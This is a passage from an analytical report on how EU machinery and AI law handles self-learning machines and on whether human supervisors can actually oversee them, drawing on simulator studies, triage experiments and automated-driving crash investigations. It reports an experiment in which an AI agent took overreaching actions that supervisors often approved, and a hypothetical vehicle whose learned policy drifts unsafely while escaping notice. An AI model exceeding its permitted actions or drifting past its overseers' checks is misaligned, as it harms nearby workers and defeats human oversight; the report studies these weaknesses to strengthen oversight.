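Frozen policies are a harder case. The preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Version A's network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. "Self-evolving" could therefore cover only machines that change during use, or any machine whose behaviour came from machine learning.

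The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, since a frozen network does not evolve. The reasons for the rule give some support to the broad reading, because a frozen network can be just as opaque and dependent on data as one that keeps learning. A prudent maker of a person detector would ask a notified body before relying on the narrow reading. Notified bodies have evidently faced such questions, since the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include a sheet on the two categories of self-evolving safety systems.

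### What does Article 14 of the AI Act add?

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers, who develop a high-risk AI system or market it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

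- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that people tend to trust automated results too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it has decided;
- stop it in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether these people can oversee the system effectively in practice is an empirical question.

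The Machinery Regulation's rules on supervisory functions ensure that a supervisor receives alerts and can stop the machine. Article 14 also requires that she can understand the system well enough to know when to stop it. For version B, she would presumably need to be told that its driving has changed.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must reflect Article 14 in the new machinery requirements, along with the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It will therefore have to require vehicles that a competent person can oversee. The Omnibus does not list Article 26, so the Commission need not require the warehouse to appoint such a person. That duty would have to come from workplace safety law.

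The new requirements will also cover only high-risk systems. An AI system in a product normally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, so the requirements would apparently not cover version B, with its separate scanner. The scanner would protect its pickers, but the AI rules would not guarantee them a supervisor who understood how the vehicle's driving had changed.

### Which standards can engineers use?

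Most engineers work from technical standards rather than directly from a statute. Once the Union has officially listed a standard, a machine that meets it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the first such listing under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission intended to carry over most existing standards, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026). Until new standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

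The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots working in the same space, including limits on contact force, and states more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. The standard covers robot arms more than vehicles, and driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

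Such standards often require that a safety function fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate for a relay or a scanner from the known failure rates of its parts. But a neural network can give a dangerous output even when every part works, for example when a picker crouches in an unusual way. Observation is a poor substitute for such an estimate, because even a fleet of twenty vehicles would have to run for decades without an injury to support a failure rate that low.

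Functional safety standards, which deal with how reliably control systems protect people, have been cautious about software that changes. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, does not recommend dynamic reconfiguration of safety software above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function, from AI that performs the function itself to AI separated so well that it cannot affect the function. The report's guidance is not binding, but it supports the same design as the law does, with the learned part kept behind conventional protection.

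### How can anyone certify a product that changes?

A notified body often assesses a machine by type examination. It studies the technical file, tests a specimen and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker must report any modification that may affect compliance and get the notified body's approval for it. This procedure relies on the machines in use still resembling the specimen.

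Twenty copies of version B would soon differ from the specimen and from one another, because each learns in different aisles. If each copy updated its network once a minute for ten hours a day, the fleet would produce 12,000 new policies daily, too many for any notified body to approve individually.

The Machinery Regulation partly avoids this problem by requiring makers to design machines that cannot change their own rules in hazardous ways. If version B later learns to endanger people, the maker sold a vehicle that never complied, even if it drove perfectly on the day of the test. The maker must then correct or recall it. This puts responsibility on somebody who could have prevented the harm, but it makes the assessor's job difficult, because testing one policy cannot show that every policy the vehicle might learn will be safe. A fixed shield can help to support that claim.

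The duty to assess risks in advance has a gap. Makers must consider hazards they can foresee from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. Version B's drift towards the pickers was foreseeable, but nobody intended it, so a maker could argue that the duty did not cover it. The ban on hazardous changes would still cover it.

People who alter a machine after sale can become legally responsible as its manufacturer, but only if the modification is "substantial", meaning that the original maker did not plan it and that it increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. If a logistics company retrains version A to drive at 3 m/s, and this requires a longer-range scanner and changes to the safety controls, the company takes on the manufacturer's duties. If it retrains the vehicle to drive closer to people and adds no protection, the definition is harder to apply, although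 the pickers may be in more danger. The definition fits version B's own learning worst, because the maker planned the learning and no person made the particular change.

Article 43 of the AI Act deals with learning more directly. Changes that a system later learns do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. The Omnibus does not list Article 43 among the articles that the Commission must reflect in the machinery rules.

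American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration, describing the changes the maker plans, how it will test them and what effects they may have. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. American factories have no equivalent. As of 2025, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had no standard specifically for robots and relied on employers' general duties and on industry standards, including the American version of ISO 10218.

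The medical approach seems the best model for version B. It would require the maker to state before the sale what the vehicle may learn and which test each new policy must pass before the vehicle uses it around people.

### How do the rules apply to the warehouse vehicle?

| Case | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, frozen | The maker can assess a vehicle with a conventional scanner. The position is unclear if the frozen network detects people. | The policy stays as assessed unless somebody modifies it. |
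| Version A with reviewed updates | The risk assessment covers the updates the maker foresees. | A certified safety system needs further approval if an update may affect compliance. Safety software versions stay in a log for five years. |
| Version B, learning on site | A notified body assesses any learning system that performs a safety function. | The vehicle must keep to its task and space, make no hazardous changes to its rules and remain correctable. |
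| Version C, evolving on site | As for B. If the vehicles work as one system, the maker also assesses how they interact. | As for B. A stop control must also reach other vehicles if it would be dangerous for them to continue. |

Reviewed updates fit the law best, because its preamble expressly mentions foreseen software updates and somebody can test, name and approve each version. The maker must still repeat the assessment properly, since calling an update "planned" does not show that the new policy is safe.

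Version C is the hardest to reconcile with the rules if its controllers evolve during shifts, because the maker cannot promise that every new controller will drive well. The maker can realistically comply only by fitting a scanner and brakes that evolution cannot alter. If the operator freezes the controllers before the shift, the law treats them much like version A's.

### Are the rules too vague or too strict?

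Cristal Standards (2025) criticises the lack of a technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour" and warns that the term may cover more than many technologists assume. The criticism is fair, because two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the frozen network in version A needs an outside assessment, and the answer affects what the maker must pay and how soon it can sell. The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation may help, but IBF Solutions reports that its publication was planned for the last quarter of 2026, only weeks before the rules apply.

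Industry groups have objected mainly to the burden of regulation. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), the technology association DIGITALEUROPE applauded the exemption for machinery, while the industry group CCIA thought that the Omnibus as a whole simplified too little. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the Omnibus rolled back recently adopted protections. About 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, so the cost of outside assessments is a serious concern.

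That argument supports lower fees and earlier standards well, but it only weakly supports letting machines change their own safety rules. The law still allows a machine to learn anything that cannot create a hazard, and makers who want more freedom can release reviewed updates instead.

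## Do human supervisors have the control that is assigned to them?

European law will require that the people who oversee some machines can notice abnormal behaviour and step in. Experiments and crash investigations show that people with this task often fail at it, sometimes even when they have plenty of time. They also show that people's sense of being in control is a poor guide to how much control they have.

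### A driving experiment with silent failures

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, Ashwin George, Lucas Suryana and colleagues at Delft measured what drivers did and what they felt. They recruited 24 students and researchers from the university, aged 23 to 36. Each sat in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h, so participants could only steer. Each trip took less than two minutes, and they had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic.

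After one manual trip, each participant made eight trips with automated steering, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both push on the wheel all the time. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually took over again once the driver had stayed below that force for a second.

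On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as a car might if its sensors missed the motorcycle. It would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. The participants knew that the automation might make such mistakes, but not when.

After each trip, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five statements covered three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed. One was about sufficient control, one was about the driver's feeling of responsibility, and three were about compatible representations: whether the car understood the driver, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they worked towards the same goal. The other two statements covered safety and trust. George and colleagues did not ask about the fourth property, operating limits, because these were the same in both modes.

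| What they compared | Result | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer in traded control (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Strongest push on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations stronger in traded control (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations shorter in traded control (p = 0.03) | Yes |
| Conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering | No clear difference between modes (p = 0.42) | No |
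| Conflict and "the car understood my intentions" | More conflict, lower rating (slope −0.34, p = 0.001) | Yes |
| Reaction time and "sufficient control" | Slower reaction, higher rating (slope 0.24, p = 0.01) | No, the opposite |

Shared control did better on most of these measures, and participants tended to rate it higher for control, understanding and cooperation. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured, since timing started at the first conflict on the wheel in shared control and at the change of authority in traded control.

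The last row of the table matters most for assessing supervisors by asking them. Participants felt more in control when they reacted more slowly. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because participants gave shared control higher ratings but reacted faster under it. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control. They had predicted fifteen links between ratings and behaviour but confirmed only one.

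That one link is also easy to misread. The automation used a path recorded in advance, not a learned policy, and never adapted to the driver, so it could not have understood anyone's intentions. Participants felt understood when the wheel did not resist their steering. A machine can therefore seem to respond to a person's reasons without doing so. The same caution applies to *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), which used Tesla drivers' accounts of their cars' behaviour to judge whether the cars tracked the drivers' reasons.

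George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for a method, not general findings about drivers. The simulator involved no real danger, the group was small and uniform, and the study considered only the driver. Each property was measured with one or a few questions, which cannot cover all of it, and most of the behavioural measures did not relate to the ratings as expected. They also stress that people may feel in control when they are not. A 90-minute session cannot show how drivers adapt over days or months.

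### Shared decisions in simulated fires and hospitals

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people worked with two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other. Both robots followed fixed rules. Before a difficult decision, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone, the robot estimated how morally sensitive the decision was. If the estimate was below a threshold, the robot made the decision itself. Otherwise it left the decision to the human, who could also take back any decision. One robot had a low threshold and left 71 per cent of decisions to the human, while the other left 19 per cent.

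Verhagen and colleagues scored each participant's control as the lowest of five measures: felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, correct interventions and a sense of moral responsibility. Participants had more control over the robot that handed them more decisions. When all the scores were ranked, the average rank was 79 for that robot and 66 for the other (p < 0.05). The scoring probably contributed to this difference, because only the more autonomous robot kept decisions that participants should have taken back. Poor interventions determined 19 per cent of the scores for the more autonomous robot and 1 per cent for the other.

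The most common weak point was understanding of the robot, which determined 39 per cent of all scores. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed the difference between the two robots, although they had used both within about an hour and one had left them almost four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. A shift supervisor who sees the same warehouse vehicle every day would probably find it harder to notice a change that happens gradually over months.

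Explanations did not raise the control score. But participants who saw the possible consequences of each option took back more decisions than those who saw only how the robot had calculated its estimate or who saw no extra information. This suggests that explanations are more useful to supervisors when they describe what could happen to people than when they describe the software.

Supervisors also need time to read explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to allocate scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic. A software agent first advised them, then split the patients with them, and finally decided alone according to values they had stated earlier. Most found the agent's explanations useful in principle but made little use of them during the task. One said that reading an explanation meant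 missing three other patients.

When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the participants changed their decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the judgments of ten non-experts. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The study cannot show how common the problem is, because it had only seven participants, who all tried the designs in the same order. It does show that professional knowledge does not always prevent automation bias.

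A larger experiment found the same mismatch between felt and actual control as the driving study. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave a similar triage task to 21 people without medical training, and varied the order of the three designs. Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between designs, even though they could not intervene when the agent decided alone. Compliance with the guidelines, as judged by a medical expert, was highest when the human and the agent divided the patients, and significantly lower when the agent decided alone. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in felt control.

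Van den Bosch and colleagues also asked participants beforehand whether age, family or profession should affect who gets a bed. The answers did not predict participants' later decisions. The researchers attribute this to their method of asking, which they say was too abstract to engage people's emotions. That is plausible, but it is also a problem for proposals such as the normative agenda, which rely on people to write down their commitments before a machine acts on them.

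Asking people to approve each action does not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In the first sample of 94 people, those who had to approve actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown, or 40 per cent. Another group first wrote four rules about what the agent could do without asking. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower, though the group had only 16 members in that sample. Badly chosen limits set in advance can therefore protect people less than a fallible supervisor does.

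### What crash investigations show about attention

Partly automated cars provide the most evidence on supervision outside the laboratory. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, analyses 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. After NHTSA excluded cases such as those where another vehicle was at fault, 211 remained in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

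For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks.

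This weakens any safety case based on reaction times. The supervisor of the warehouse vehicle has 1.5 seconds to press the button and needs one, but she was presumably expecting a fault when her reaction time was measured. After hours without a fault, she may take much longer or not be looking at the screen.

Another 111 crashes began when drivers apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. Of the 55 crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds. This is the failure of compatible representations that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had described.

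NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in more detail two collisions in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at night, at over 70 miles an hour, while BlueCruise was driving. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's entertainment and navigation screen. A camera monitored the driver's eyes, but even a short glance at the road reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and speeding, and was probably using her phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. In both cases, the car immediately ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle.

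These investigations can explain how supervision fails, but not how often, because drivers who intervene in time do not appear in crash records. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* finds distracted driving in 28.7 per cent of crashes with partly automated vehicles and 9.8 per cent of others. Automation may not explain this difference, because journalists may be more likely to mention distraction when a car was driving itself, and people who use automation may differ from those who don't.

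Still, the crashes fit decades of psychological evidence that people become less attentive during long periods of watching. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more after the first half-hour. Later research on driving, summarised by George and colleagues, found that passive monitoring gives drivers too little to do, so they become less vigilant and react more slowly. As automation increases, people also feel less strongly that they are causing what happens, and become less willing to accept responsibility for it. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, an editorial of May 2026, adds that people can lose skills they no longer practise. A supervisor may therefore be least able to take over when a machine has worked well for a long time.

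### Does the supervisor only absorb the blame?

Critics argue that a supervisor in this position is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The supervisor protects the manufacturer's reputation rather than the people near the machine.

Some evidence suggests that human supervisors are blamed for failures they had limited ability to prevent. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, observe that people seem to hold the driver primarily responsible when a partly automated car crashes. They consider this unreasonable, since drivers find it hard to stay vigilant and to take over immediately. The law can also hold the driver responsible. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian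 in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel, prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the crash led to both criminal and civil actions.

Supervisors may even accept the blame. In the Delft experiment, participants felt highly responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them that they were. A manufacturer can produce the same feeling by stating in the manual that the supervisor is responsible, whether or not she can prevent harm. Her sense of responsibility is therefore weak evidence that the tracing condition holds, because tracing also requires her to understand what the machine can do.

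The charge is strongest where the supervisor has too little time to act, as when version B of the warehouse vehicle has learned to brake late. It is weaker where the driver could see the obstacle for five seconds or more. A driver who uses a phone at 72 miles an hour in a 45 mph zone has done something wrong, regardless of what the car was doing.

But the driver's share of the blame does not excuse the manufacturer. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse. Tesla accepted in its recall filing that the controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. Designers who can foresee that people will stop watching are in the same position as the training team that could foresee a type of collision. They should either keep people attentive or build a machine that does not depend on their attention.

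### Can better design restore control?

One reply is that supervisors fail because their equipment is poor. The driving experiment partly supports this, since people reacted faster when they kept their hands on a wheel they shared with the automation. NHTSA observed that when drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from getting involved. The other manufacturers' systems NHTSA tested let drivers correct the steering and then resumed by themselves.

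However, shared steering requires one person for each machine, so a supervisor who watches twenty vehicles on a screen cannot steer them all this way. Designers also face a conflict between attention and safety. Participants in the Delft study felt more responsible when they had to make corrections, but a machine that needs frequent correction is more dangerous.

Training by itself seems less promising. It can teach supervisors what a machine cannot do, which many of them don't know. But Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The health professionals who deferred to ten non-experts fit that conclusion. The AI Act sensibly requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough.

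Giving people more authority helps only if they have the capacity to use it. When the triage agent took over some patients, several professionals felt they had to keep watching those patients as well as their own, because they could no longer use the beds the agent filled. Monitoring the human supervisor also has limits, as the cameras in the Ford crashes showed. In response to those crashes, the NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, federal performance standards and compulsory recording of crash data.

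The most useful thing a warehouse could do is test the supervisor as it tests the vehicle. Staff could stage faults with a dummy at unannounced times and record how often she stops the vehicle in time. If she catches 30 out of 30, the site can be about 95 per cent confident that she misses fewer than one in ten. Waiting for 30 real faults would take two and a half years at one a month. If she misses many of the staged faults, the site should stop counting her as a safeguard and slow the vehicle down or separate it from the pickers.

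### People who supervise learners and swarms

Hardly any of this evidence concerns machines that learn while in use. The firefighting robots and triage agents followed fixed rules, and the simulated car followed a fixed path. In the closest studies, people correct a robot during training.

In *MILE* (2025), people could take over a real robot at any time, and the researchers retrained its policy on these interventions between rounds. People intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Anyone who intervenes that often stays alert, so the study provides little evidence about a supervisor who might need to act once a month. It was also designed to predict when people would intervene, not to test whether they understood how the policy had changed.

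*Q-OIL* (2026) examined the quality of such corrections. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. Measured against a fully trained policy, the human correction was better than what the robot would have done in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. Some learning methods allow for this. One described in *UniIntervene++* treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so the policy learns that something was wrong even if the correction was poor.

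Studies of swarms concentrate on workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a swarm through a helper robot, either by steering it directly or by giving it general commands. Direct steering gave them finer control but required constant attention, and 14 of the 24 preferred giving commands. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) measured the strain on 18 volunteers who planned a swarm's tasks with the help of a language model. Strain was higher when a plan failed and they had to return to the model for another, which is when a supervisor most needs spare attention.

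In *Fluidic Body* (2026), people who directed a swarm with one hand felt in control while it followed them, and less so once robots were lost and it stopped following. Their sense of control was accurate, probably because the failure was visible. In a fleet like version C, whose controllers evolve during a shift, a faulty controller could spread from one vehicle to another while everything on the screen looks normal.

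None of these studies tested whether a supervisor notices that a machine already in use has changed its behaviour. *Q-OIL* gives one reason to doubt that she would, because its participants tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress. Version B makes better progress as it learns to drive closer to the pickers, so a supervisor with the same habit would not intervene.
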